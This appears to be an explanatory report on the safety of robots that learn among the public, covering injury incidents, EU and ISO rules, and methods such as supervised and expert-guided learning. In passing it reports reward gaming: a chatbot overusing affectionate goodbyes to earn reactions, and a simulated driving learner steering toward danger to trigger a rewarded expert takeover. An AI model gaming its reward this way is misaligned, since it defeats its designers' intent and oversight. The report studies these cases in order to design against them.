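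Other parts of the system did constrain what the robot said. The language model had a prepared database about the mall and a fixed character to play, and the robot accepted speech only from people nearby. Song and colleagues do not describe any check on replies before the robot spoke them. Supplying facts reduces errors but does not rule them out. The developers of *NarraGuide* (2025), a museum robot, told its language model to use only the information provided, but it still sometimes made things up when people asked about anything else. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (2025) points out that a museum robot using a language model can easily say "I love you" to a visitor, which a scripted one might never do.

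Designers can restrict the robot's words more tightly. *Sympathy Begins with a Smile, Intelligence Begins with a Word* (2017) describes a Pepper robot that chose among eight actions, such as greeting someone or giving directions. Its words came from prepared sentences, a database and a chatbot that filled in templates. People could in principle read all of this beforehand, but such a robot handles unforeseen questions poorly.

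*ELLA* (2026) describes a storytelling robot for young children. Its developers built a tool for reviewing stories and questions in advance, and a separate model checks the robot's live replies and triggers a new one if it detects unsafe content. This resembles action replacement, except that the checker is a trained model and can make mistakes. A check for unsafe content would also miss polite but wrong directions.

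Okafuji and colleagues limited only the robot's opening phrase, which filled the pause while the language model prepared its main answer. The phrase could have at most ten Japanese characters and could not state facts, make suggestions or agree strongly. The researchers still judged 20 of 251 phrases to be failures. Half were cut-off fragments, and most of the rest were vague questions. When one visitor asked where Uniqlo was, the robot asked whether they were looking for something. The limits kept the phrases harmless but did not ensure that they fit the conversation.

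Keeping the words out of the learner's control has one clear benefit. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot whose training rewarded replies likely to earn a "love" reaction. When this reward was weighted strongly, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent, and the chatbot began to overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!" A mall robot that could learn its own words might similarly learn that saying goodbye early produces closure, or that giving half an answer produces another turn. The six styles gave the robot no way to do either deliberately. But the restriction also meant that if the language model kept sending people to the wrong floor, the learner could not correct the directions, only change how fast and at what length the robot gave them.

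## Have fixed behaviours prevented physical harm in public places?

Robots with fixed or tightly limited behaviour have injured members of the public, several of them children. Nothing in the news reports suggests that any of these robots was learning from the people around it, so exploration probably did not cause the injuries. A shorter list of behaviours would have prevented only some of the injuries.

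### A patrol and a chess move

On 7 July 2016, a Knightscope K5 security robot and a 16-month-old boy collided in a shopping mall in Palo Alto, California. The collision left the boy with a scraped leg and a swollen foot. The robot was patrolling a set route, according to IBTimes UK's *Security robot floors toddler at US shopping mall*.

Crowe (2016), in *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*, gives two accounts of the collision. The boy's mother said that the robot hit his head, knocked him face down and kept moving forward. Knightscope said that the robot veered left to avoid him, that he ran backwards into its front corner, and that it then stopped. Even by the company's account, the robot did not detect the contact. Its sensors registered no vibration, and its motors did not cut out as they would when the robot hits an obstacle. The K5 weighs 136 kilograms and a child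 of his age about 10, so the impact may have been too slight for sensors that engineers had set up for heavier obstacles.

The robot was only driving and steering round people, so there was almost nothing to remove from its list of behaviours. Better contact sensing or a lighter body would have been more useful.

The chess robot that broke a boy's finger in Moscow in July 2022 also had very few behaviours to choose from. It took one of the seven-year-old's pieces off the board, and he quickly moved another piece onto the same square. According to The Washington Times (2022), the robot then reached for the new piece and closed on his finger, and adults struggled for about 15 seconds to free him. AP's *Chess-playing robot breaks child's finger at Moscow event* (2022) quotes the president of the Moscow Chess Federation, who told a Russian news agency that the robot had appeared at many earlier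 events without incident.

 

The operators had assumed that players would keep their hands away until the robot finished its turn. *Chess-playing robot breaks boy's finger at Moscow tournament* (Angelova and McCluskey, 2022) quotes the president as saying that the boy should have given the robot time, but also that the operators had apparently overlooked some flaws. The federation's vice-president said that there were safety rules and the child had apparently broken them (Michigan Public, 2022).

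A chess robot has to pick up pieces, so its designers could not have left out the grasp, but they could have restricted when it starts and stops. They could have excluded any position with a hand near the square from the grasp's initiation set, and written a stopping rule that opened the gripper as soon as it touched anything other than a chess piece. A weaker gripper would have been simpler, since a few newtons are enough to lift a chess piece.

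### Kicks, dances and a fall

On 12 November 2025, a kindergarten took a group of children to the science museum in Xiangyang, China, to watch a humanoid robot. 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes what the mother of a five-year-old girl saw on the museum's video. The children stood around the robot while an employee controlled it. The robot took two steps forward, spun and kicked the girl, who had not moved, in the mouth. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches.

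The museum said that the operator had misjudged the safe distance, and that the robot was rehearsing, not giving a scheduled show. The mother replied that there had been no barrier, warning line or attendant. On 1 June 2026, another humanoid kicked a boy in the abdomen during a martial-arts show at an amusement park in Urumqi. He was not seriously hurt. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, this show also had no clear barriers, and nobody has established why the kick hit him.

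A shorter list of behaviours would probably have prevented both injuries, because neither robot needed to kick while children stood within reach. Designers who wanted to keep the kick could have made it available only when nobody was nearby, but they would also have had to allow for the steps the robot takes before kicking. If each step covers 0.3 metres and the robot's leg reaches 0.6 metres, a child 1.1 metres away is out of reach when the robot sets off, but two steps towards the child bring the robot within 0.5 metres, close enough to kick.

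In Xiangyang, a person chose the behaviour. An operator can choose a dangerous behaviour at the wrong moment, just as a learning algorithm can. The safety proof for options holds whether a person or an algorithm chooses, but it requires every available behaviour to be safe in every situation where it is allowed to start. A spinning kick that can start without a check for people nearby does not meet that condition.

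Staff at some venues already restrict what their robots do. The manager of another Chinese amusement park told the news magazine 中国新闻周刊 that his staff allow no large, fast movements while a robot is interacting with children, and clear the crowd before any big move (*5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应*, 2026). He added that the industry has no common standard and that such precautions are voluntary. Staff at the Xiangyang museum said in August 2026 that the robot there generally danced and made simple gestures (*宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应*, 羊城晚报, 2026).

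Dance routines can also injure people. On 21 March 2026, a humanoid in Shaanxi province hit a boy in the face with its arm during a routine that included spins and kicks. Asianet Newsable reported that the robot was inside a cordoned-off area and continued its programmed routine even as handlers rushed in to restrain it. The organisers apparently assumed that the cordon would keep people out of reach. If a robot's body stays within two metres of a central point and its arm reaches another 0.7 metres, a cordon two metres from that point leaves the front row within reach. Removing the kicks would not have prevented this danger, but a wider cordon would have, as would a rule that stopped the dance when someone came too close.

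A list of permitted behaviours can also omit those that start automatically. In February 2026, a humanoid lost its balance at a show in China, thrashed about on the ground and kicked a man, apparently its operator, in the nose. Landymore's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* quotes Eren Chen, who says he works for another robot company. Chen blamed reinforcement learning, which he said had trained the robot to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall. He was judging from a video and may work for a competitor, so his diagnosis is tentative. If he is right, the robot had learned this behaviour before the show and nobody there chose it. Removing kicks from the programme would then not have helped, because the dangerous movement was part of getting up.

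### Why the cases give no accident rate

These cases cannot be used to calculate an accident rate, because nobody has counted how many hours robots like these spend among the public or how many minor injuries never reach the news. They also provide no comparison between learning and non-learning robots, because nobody ran a learning version of the same machine in the same place. Several of the accidents are also poorly documented. For example, the OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025), an AI-written summary, attributes an incident in Tianjin to "a programming or sensor error", which is too vague to show whether any restriction would have helped.

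The run of accidents in 2025 and 2026 may be partly due to the growing number of robots in use. 中国新闻周刊 cites an estimate that China's robot rental market was worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and would exceed 10 billion in 2026. Ten times as many robot shows would lead to about ten times as many accidents, even if each show were as safe as before.

### Protection below the learner

A robot usually has several safeguards that work regardless of what its learning algorithm does. The most basic are low mass and low speed. The energy of a moving robot is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed, so tripling the speed multiplies the energy by nine. If the museum's greeting robot weighs 40 kilograms, it carries 0.8 joules at 0.2 metres per second and 7.2 joules at 0.6. The K5 typically travelled at about one mile an hour, but it is heavier, so it carried about 14 joules. Engineers can enforce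 a speed limit in the motor controller, where it holds even if the learning software fails.

Force limits restrict how hard a joint or gripper can push. The robot in Urumqi was probably a Unitree G1. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) gives the robot's weight as roughly 70 pounds (32 kilograms) and its joint torque as more than 100 newton-metres. That torque can produce a force of about 170 newtons at the end of a 60-centimetre leg, and a leg that is already swinging can hit harder. A robot that only waves needs far less torque, and its designers can choose motors that cannot produce more.

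Bumpers cut power to the wheels when something touches them, but the robot still travels a little further. If the motors take 0.1 seconds to respond and the brakes then slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second, a robot moving at 0.2 metres per second travels 3 centimetres after contact, and one moving at 0.6 metres per second travels 15. Soft padding can absorb 3 centimetres much more easily than 15. Bumpers also work only if they detect the contact, which the K5's sensors did not do.

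An emergency stop works only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button in time. It could have freed the chess player sooner, if it released the gripper instead of locking it. It would probably not have prevented the kick in Xiangyang. The museum said the operator misjudged the safe distance, and an operator who thinks people are far enough away sees no reason to press the button. Cutting the power can also be dangerous, because a two-legged robot may then fall on someone.

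A separate collision-avoidance system tracks people and slows, stops or diverts the robot before contact. Shiomi and colleagues tested a mall robot that kept such a system as a backup to its more sociable way of moving. These systems need good sensors and enough time to react. Most collision-avoidance software for wheeled robots checks only the path of the base, so a swinging arm needs a separate check.

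#### What a low injury count means

These safeguards make it hard to attribute the safety of a field study to a restricted action space. The canopy in Toronto could not move towards anyone, and the small Sotas in the Japanese office and mall stayed where the researchers had put them. Lindsey drove among visitors, but it had bumpers and emergency buttons. Any of these robots would have been unlikely to injure anyone even if it had chosen its approved behaviours at random or from a much longer list.

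Most studies are also far too short to reveal rare injuries. Before the 2016 collision, Knightscope's robots had operated for more than 35,000 hours without a reported incident, according to the company. If a robot injured someone once every 35,000 hours on average, the chance of an injury during the Toronto learner's 15 hours would be about 0.04 per cent. Lindsey's eight weeks of learning lasted at most 336 hours if the museum opened for six hours every day, so the chance would be about 1 per cent. Even if nobody was hurt in that time, this would be fair evidence only that injuries happen less often than once every 112 hours.

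Knightscope's figure may be too favourable because it covers only reported incidents. The boy's parents said a security guard had told them the robot had hurt another child a few days earlier.

To measure the restriction's effect, researchers would have to run restricted and less restricted learners on the same robot with the same safeguards. Padalkar compared the two on a simulated arm and found that the template prevented collisions. No study has reported injury data from such a comparison involving the public. It would need either a very long trial or a substitute for injuries, such as how often the bumpers or the collision-avoidance system activated.

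### What the rules require

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements for machinery, including many robots. Most of it applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Manufacturers must first eliminate hazards through design, or minimise them where that is impossible. They must then add protective measures against the remaining risks, and only then rely on warnings and training. They must also allow for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", including misuse that results from readily predictable human behaviour. This would seem to cover a child moving a chess piece too soon, so a manufacturer could not simply blame the child for breaking the rules.

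Annex III of the regulation has extra requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", but a robot whose choice of greeting changes with experience would probably count as partially self-evolving. An expert-designed action space would help its manufacturer meet some of the requirements in the annex:

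| Requirement in Annex III | What a restricted set contributes | What designers still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space | The list of behaviours helps define the task | Limit where the robot and its limbs can go |
| Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazardous situation, even during learning | The learner can change only what designers left open | Show that no permitted setting, combination or sequence is hazardous |
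| The risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour | Designers know every behaviour the robot can use | Consider where, when and how often it may come to use each one |
| It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe | Staff can remove a behaviour from the list | Provide a way to do this while the robot is in service |
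| Protection against hazardous contact and psychological stress must suit spaces that people share with machines | Designers can leave out violent or alarming movements | Deal with bad timing and unexpected contact |
| An emergency stop must be available at all times, with limited exceptions, as a backup to other safeguards | Nothing | Fit the device and the other safeguards |

The requirement about task and movement space comes closest to an expert-designed action space, but it is broader and weaker. Designers do not have to write a list of behaviours, since a robot with raw motor control could comply if other software kept it to its task and within its area. A robot could also stay within both limits and still kick a child standing there, so the other requirements have to cover that danger.

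Planned learning within approved limits has another legal advantage. The regulation defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that affects safety in certain ways. If the manufacturer planned for the robot to vary its speed between 0.2 and 0.6 metres per second, a learned change within that range should not count as a substantial modification.

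The regulation also gives manufacturers a reason to keep learning out of the safety system. According to a European Parliament summary, a third party must assess six categories, including safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A manufacturer can avoid that category by letting the robot learn which greeting to use and leaving collision avoidance to software that does not learn.

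Some public robots may fall outside these rules. The regulation exempts machines designed specially for research and temporary use in laboratories, but a museum hall is unlikely to count as a laboratory. It also exempts specific equipment for fairgrounds and amusement parks. Exhibitors may show other non-compliant machines if they put up a sign saying so, but they must take adequate measures to protect people during demonstrations.

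International standards give manufacturers more detailed guidance. The main one for robots outside industry and medicine is ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers "personal care robots", according to DIN's *Robotics*, a German catalogue entry. The second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was still a final draft in June 2026, so the 2014 edition remained current. The draft covers personal and commercial service robots and includes requirements for physical contact with people. Like the EU regulation, it focuses on hazards, and a list of approved behaviours would be only one way to reduce them.

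A newer working draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, is meant to set out rules common to industrial and service robots. It describes industrial workplaces as closed to the public or open only with restrictions, whereas people of any age or ability may use service robots. Contact forces acceptable in a factory may therefore be too high for a museum.

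## How can a robot gain new behaviours after it has met the public?

A museum that keeps its robot for years will probably want to add to the robot's fixed list of behaviours, since gaps in the list matter more the longer the robot stays in service. It may also want to let the robot use the listed behaviours in ways nobody planned. In either case, someone has to judge whether the new behaviour is fit for visitors. The available methods differ mainly in who judges and when.

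### A teacher who can stop every action

In SPARC (supervised progressively autonomous robot competencies), a person can stop any action before the robot carries it out. Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues tested it in two primary schools in Plymouth, England (*Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, 2019). A small humanoid robot tutored children aged 8 to 10 as they played a touchscreen game about food webs, in which they had to keep ten animals fed.

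The robot had 655 actions of seven types, such as moving an animal closer to its food, reminding the child of the rules, and offering congratulations. The number is large mainly because moving the mouse towards the wheat and moving the frog towards the fly count as different actions. The researchers had written the robot's sentences in advance, so its action space was still expert-designed.

At first the robot did nothing by itself during the game. A teacher, a psychology student with little knowledge of machine learning, watched on a tablet and chose the robot's actions. She also marked which features of the game mattered to each choice, such as the mouse's energy, and the software stored the action with the values of those features. Twice a second, the software compared the current state of the game, described by 210 numbers, with the stored examples to find a close match. Comparing only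 the marked features helped the robot learn from few examples, because two moments in a game rarely match on all 210 numbers.

When the software found a good match, it proposed that action on the tablet. The teacher could accept it, cancel it or choose something else. If she did nothing, the robot carried it out after a short delay. The software recorded accepted actions with a reward of 1 and cancelled ones with −1.

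The study involved 75 children, 25 in each of three conditions. The first group had a passive robot that gave instructions but no help during the game. The second had the robot that was learning from the teacher. The third had the same robot after training, with software that accepted every proposal automatically.

Training took a little over three hours and roughly 1,200 actions, far fewer than the 27,000 the Toronto canopy's learner took. The autonomous robot timed its actions much as the teacher had, though it used some types more or less often than she did. It also reproduced her omissions, never using one of the seven types and almost never using another, so her teaching had in practice shortened the list of actions.

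Children with the supervised or autonomous robot discovered more correct pairs of animal and food than those with the passive robot, but they did not learn more. Children with the passive robot gained on average 12 per cent of the knowledge they had lacked at the start, compared with 11 per cent for the supervised robot and 14 per cent for the autonomous one. These differences are too small to be meaningful. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that a random or hand-written policy might have done as well as the learned one, but they tested neither, leaving the same gap as in the Toronto and Lincoln studies.

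The numbers of proposals the teacher accepted, proposals she cancelled and actions she chose herself stayed about the same from the first child to the last, although her workload was supposed to fall as the robot improved. In the first minute of one game with the 23rd child, she accepted two of the robot's eight proposals, replaced two with other actions and told the robot to wait after the other four. She said that the robot had become easy to control, but that she still tended to cancel valid proposals. Some cancellations therefore reflect her caution more than the robot's mistakes.

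The main risk during training is that the teacher approves actions by default. The robot proposed actions so often that the teacher sometimes lacked time to assess them, and a teacher who looks away for a few seconds approves whatever the robot proposes in that time.

The handover to autonomy is the other weak point. The robot became autonomous because the supervised group had reached 25 children, without having to pass a test first, though the teacher and another adult stayed in the room. A museum would need its own criterion, such as 300 consecutive proposals that a supervisor judges harmless. That would be fair evidence that at most 1 per cent of proposals are harmful, which could still mean 30 harmful behaviours a day if the robot performs 3,000.

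### A guardian who takes over

Nobody can approve every action of a robot that makes several decisions a second. In expert-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, the learner acts freely until it is about to do something dangerous, and then an expert takes control, as a driving instructor does. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents a version for simulated cars. The method resembles a shield, but the learner also learns from what the expert does after taking over.

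Their guardian measures the danger of an action by the probability that the expert would take it. If that probability is below a threshold η, the expert acts instead. Suppose η is 0.05 and, in some situation, the museum's expert would greet 60 per cent of the time, wait 38 per cent and approach 2 per cent. The guardian then lets the robot greet or wait, but blocks an approach.

This gives strong protection when the list of behaviours is short. If the expert never has more than a 1 per cent chance of choosing something unsafe, no unsafe behaviour can reach the 5 per cent threshold, so the guardian blocks every unsafe behaviour. The only immediate risk left is that the expert chooses something unsafe after taking over.

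Steering and braking are continuous, so that argument does not apply to the cars. Peng and colleagues instead prove an upper limit on the expected number of failures, with later ones discounted:

ε/(1 − γ) × [1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ)]

Here ε is the expert's chance of an unsafe action at each step, γ is the discount rate, and K measures how wide a range of actions the guardian allows. With an expert that fails once in 10,000 steps, γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K = 1, the limit is 0.01 × 120 = 1.2 failures. A better expert therefore makes training safer, but even a very good one doesn't guarantee training without a crash.

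In the main experiments, the expert was a trained policy that completed 86 per cent of its test drives. After 200,000 steps, or about 11 hours of driving, the learner completed 85 per cent without help. Weaker experts led to more crashes during training.

The researchers also penalized the learner for causing interventions. When they removed this penalty, the learner steered straight for the edge of the road, where the expert would take over and earn the reward. It then failed every test drive without the expert. A greeting robot could go wrong in the same way. If an employee steps in whenever the robot bothers a visitor and persuades the visitor to stay, the robot earns reward for bothering people unless it is penalized for each intervention.

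In a small further test, a person with a steering wheel acted as guardian on one simulated map. The other two learners in the table had no guardian, only a limit on expected cost.

| Learner | Training steps | Failures during training | Successful test drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human guardian | 15,000 | 6 | 90% |
| SAC with a cost limit | 185,000 | 453 | 94% |
| PPO with a cost limit | 200,000 | 285 | 60% |

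SAC had about 74 times as many failures as training with a human guardian. It failed about six times as often per step and took twelve times as many steps to finish training. Faster learning therefore contributed more to the reduction in failures than the guardian's interventions did at each step. Even with a person watching the whole time, there were about six failures in roughly 50 minutes of simulated driving.

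A guardian decides whether an action is dangerous just before or during the action. That may be soon enough to stop a robot from driving into someone, but it is too late when a greeting has already startled a visitor. SPARC's approval beforehand suits greetings better, and a few seconds' delay matters less for a greeting than on a road.

### New policies without a supervisor

A robot can also invent new ways to use its approved actions and keep the ones that earn the most reward. *A-EXP4* (Jin, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, 2019) did this with a suitcase-shaped robot meant to guide blind people through crowds. The robot could only make a sound or stay silent, but it invented new rules for choosing between the two based on the positions, speeds and directions of the four nearest pedestrians.

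The robot keeps a set of such rules, each with a weight, and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. It then receives a large penalty if anyone is within about 1.5 metres and a small one if it made a sound. The software converts these penalties into a loss l between 0 and 1 and multiplies the rule's weight by e^(−ηl), where η is now a learning rate. If there are two rules, each with a weight of 1, a learning rate of 0.5 and a loss of 0.8 reduce the weight of the rule the robot used to 0.67, and its chance of being picked next falls from 50 to 40 per cent.

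The algorithm described so far is a standard one called EXP4, which can only reweight the rules it started with. A-EXP4 sometimes tries a variation on an existing rule, favouring rules that have done well. After enough trials, it averages the variations, weighted by reward, and adds the result to the set as a new rule. For example, if a rule's only setting were the distance at which to make a sound, and 1.5 metres had earned a reward of 0.4 while 3 metres had earned 0.8, the new rule would use (0.4 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 3)/1.2 = 2.5 metres. The software also groups similar rules and drops those with low weights.

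Jin and colleagues ran 50 simulated trials in which the type of pedestrian kept changing. A-EXP4 earned up to 40 per cent more reward than EXP4, whose two starting rules suited other kinds of pedestrian. Dropping bad rules mattered because they otherwise piled up and made good ones harder to find.

The researchers then took the robot down a long hallway, where it generally kept to its path without giving way. They counted 111 instances of a pedestrian within a metre of the robot, compared with 296 for the baseline policy. The paper does not give the number of pedestrians for each policy, so a busier hallway during the baseline runs could explain part of the difference. The researchers didn't ask pedestrians how they felt about the sounds. The penalty for making a sound was the same whether a person calmly stepped aside or jumped, so the robot couldn't learn to tell these reactions apart.

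In A-EXP4, no person approves new rules, and they are tested only by the reward they earn. This is tolerable because every rule chooses between the same two approved actions, so the worst rules would have the robot make a sound constantly or never. But never making a sound is harmless only if the robot can stop for someone who hasn't seen it, so a robot that keeps to its path needs separate collision avoidance before it can safely try new rules.

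*Online Context Learning for Socially Compliant Navigation* (2024) extends online adaptation to how a robot moves among people. Its method has two layers, which could let designers test one thoroughly and confine the learning to the other.

#### An android that outdid its teacher

An android receptionist that encouraged customers in a Japanese shopping mall to use hand sanitiser started by learning from a person's example and later went beyond it. Researchers first used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from demonstrations what reward the demonstrator seems to be pursuing and trains a policy to pursue it. According to RIKEN's *Behavior Learning*, a Japanese research team's account of its work, the android performed about as well as a well-trained human operator after this training.

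A robot that learns only by imitation tends not to surpass its teacher. In a 10-day trial, the researchers therefore switched the android to ordinary reinforcement learning with only occasional rewards, and compared four schedules for gradually reducing the influence of the demonstrations. The android developed a more proactive strategy than the human expert's and, RIKEN reports, eventually performed better.

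Starting from a competent policy spares the public the first days of learning, when a robot such as the one at the Japanese office entrance acts more or less at random. The risk comes later, as the demonstrations lose influence. At first, the operator's manners limit how pushy the android can be, even if nobody wrote those limits down. As those limits weaken, the android's behaviour depends more on the reward. If the reward counts people who use the sanitiser but not people who feel pestered, "more proactive" behaviour may be a mixed success. Designers could turn the operator's habits, such as never addressing the same person twice, into permanent rules before the influence of the demonstrations starts to fade.

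### Learning elsewhere

Designers can avoid practising on visitors altogether by training a new behaviour somewhere else and adding the finished version to the list. Padalkar's arm learned to pour in a laboratory, and Liu and colleagues' robot learned in simulation to carry a cup past a person. A museum could release such a behaviour in five steps:

1. Train it in simulation or with staff who have agreed to take part, then freeze it so that it stops changing.
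2. Specify where it may start and when it must stop.
3. Test it in every situation where it may start, with some people who have never seen the robot.
4. Check that another behaviour may start wherever this one can stop, and look for combinations that might do harm.
5. Release it for a few hours a day with an employee watching, and withdraw it if it causes trouble.

The fourth step grows fastest as behaviours are added. A sixth behaviour for the museum's robot raises the number of combinations of behaviour and situation only from 60 to 72. But it raises the number of ordered pairs of behaviours from 25 to 36, and the number of sequences of three from 125 to 216.

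The fifth step matters because the learner still decides when to use the new behaviour and at first has no experience with it. An algorithm that gives a bonus to seldom-tried actions, as Lindsey's did, may use a new behaviour heavily in the first few days after its release. The public would then most often see the behaviour that designers know least about. A daily cap would prevent this but slow learning.

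Staff can supply new behaviours as well as help a robot practise. Robohub describes a project in which researchers recorded a human shopkeeper selling cameras. Software grouped similar movements and phrases into a set of typical actions, and a second program learned to predict which one the shopkeeper would use in each situation. A robot that followed these predictions behaved correctly 84.8 per cent of the time, although its speech recognition was only 76.8 per cent accurate.

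That is impressive for a list nobody wrote by hand, but about one choice in seven was wrong, so the method is more useful for proposing behaviours than for approving them. A person can read through the extracted actions, remove those that only make sense for a human shopkeeper, and test the rest as they would any other behaviour.

Training away from the public works less well for behaviours whose value depends on how strangers react. Employees know the robot and are paid to take part, and simulated visitors behave as their programmers expect. Tests with either group can show that a new greeting doesn't hit anyone or play too loudly, but the robot still has to learn in public whether the greeting will attract people ten weeks into the summer holidays.

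#### Who signs off

Researchers usually agree a robot's behaviour with whoever runs the site. *From Metrics to Meaning* (2026) reports that, before a 12-day trial in a Japanese bedding shop, researchers met the manager to settle the robot's role, what it could say, and how staff would work with it. Mall authorities and a university ethics committee approved the large Osaka trial described in *Behavioral Assessment of a Humanoid Robot When Attracting Pedestrians in a Mall*.

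A shop manager knows what will irritate customers, and an ethics committee considers consent and foreseeable harm, but neither normally measures stopping distances. They approve a plan before the trial begins. If the robot gains a behaviour in week six, that approval covers it only if the plan described what kinds of behaviour might be added later and what tests they would have to pass.

### General-purpose robot models

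Robot foundation models could make new behaviours much easier to produce. These large neural networks learn from data on many tasks, often from many robots, and can follow instructions in ordinary language. Engineers can connect one to a robot in two quite different ways.

In the first approach, the model chooses from a list of skills, as in the maritime museum's guide robot. The model may interpret an unexpected request correctly, but the robot can respond only with behaviours that designers have tested. In the options framework, the model replaces the policy that chooses among options but doesn't change the options themselves, so the safety proof still applies.

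In the second approach, the model outputs motion directly. Such systems, often called vision-language-action models, take camera images and a written or spoken instruction and produce movement commands. If one controls seven joints 50 times a second, a three-second wave consists of 1,050 numbers. Those numbers may be different for the next wave, because the visitor is standing somewhere else. There is no list of behaviours to check, so protection has to come from speed and force limits, collision avoidance, or a check on each action.

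Even with its weights frozen, such a model can still produce a movement that nobody has seen when it gets a new instruction or encounters an unfamiliar object. Updates are also harder to test. Adding a sixth behaviour to a list leaves the first five unchanged, but retraining a single network to add a skill may change its other skills, so the museum would have to run all 72 tests, not just the 12 new ones.

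#### In shops and on the street

General-purpose robots are already serving the public. The Galbot G1, a wheeled humanoid 1.73 metres tall, works in a shop in Wuhan that has no human sales staff. According to the Chinese news report *人形机器人“上岗”武汉一零售商店* (九派新闻, 2026), customers order and pay on a tablet at the shop's window, and the robot picks up the product and hands it over, all in under a minute. It can also greet people, explain products, sing, dance and tell jokes. The same model works in more than a hundred supermarkets, pharmacies and tourist sites in China.

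*A New Store in Hong Kong Has No Human Employees* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a similar shop, operating around the clock, was due to open in Hong Kong, and that the company plans another 100 in ten cities. *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (China Daily, 2026) reports that executives at AgiBot, another Chinese manufacturer, expected the industry to reach large-scale commercial use in 2026, though they have an obvious interest in saying so.

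The Wuhan shop's restrictions on its robot don't depend on the robot's software. Customers choose from a tablet menu, so they can't ask for a task that nobody anticipated, and they stand at a window while the robot fetches the goods. Even a model that outputs motion directly would have a narrow range of tasks and few chances to hit anyone there, but it would have far more chances on a crowded pavement. An AI-powered humanoid walked down New York's packed Fifth Avenue on 3 December 2026, according to AFP's *Humanoid AI robot seeks to win over skeptical New Yorkers* (2026).

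Robots can also be tested in homes. Shen and Du (2026) report in *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* that the first 100 SeeLight S1 robots have entered household testing. One of them prepared breakfast in a model apartment in under eight minutes. Unlike the passers-by on Fifth Avenue, a household can agree to take part in a trial.

There is little public information on whether any of these robots learn on the job. In Wuhan, students from the vocational college that set up the shop with Galbot maintain the robot, trace faults, tune its settings and improve how it handles the shop's tasks. The college's vice-president says the students deal with crowds, changing surroundings and failed grasps that a classroom simulation would leave out. 九派新闻 does not mention the robot learning from customers, or a test that a student's change must pass before the robot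 serves the next customer.

Updates by people have a clear advantage over learning on site, because people can test each change before the public meets it. But an update can also spread a mistake much further. A robot that learns a faulty behaviour by itself affects the visitors to one museum, but if a company sent a faulty update to a hundred shops, each serving 200 customers a day, 20,000 people would meet it on the first day. Releasing the update to one shop first would reduce that to 200.
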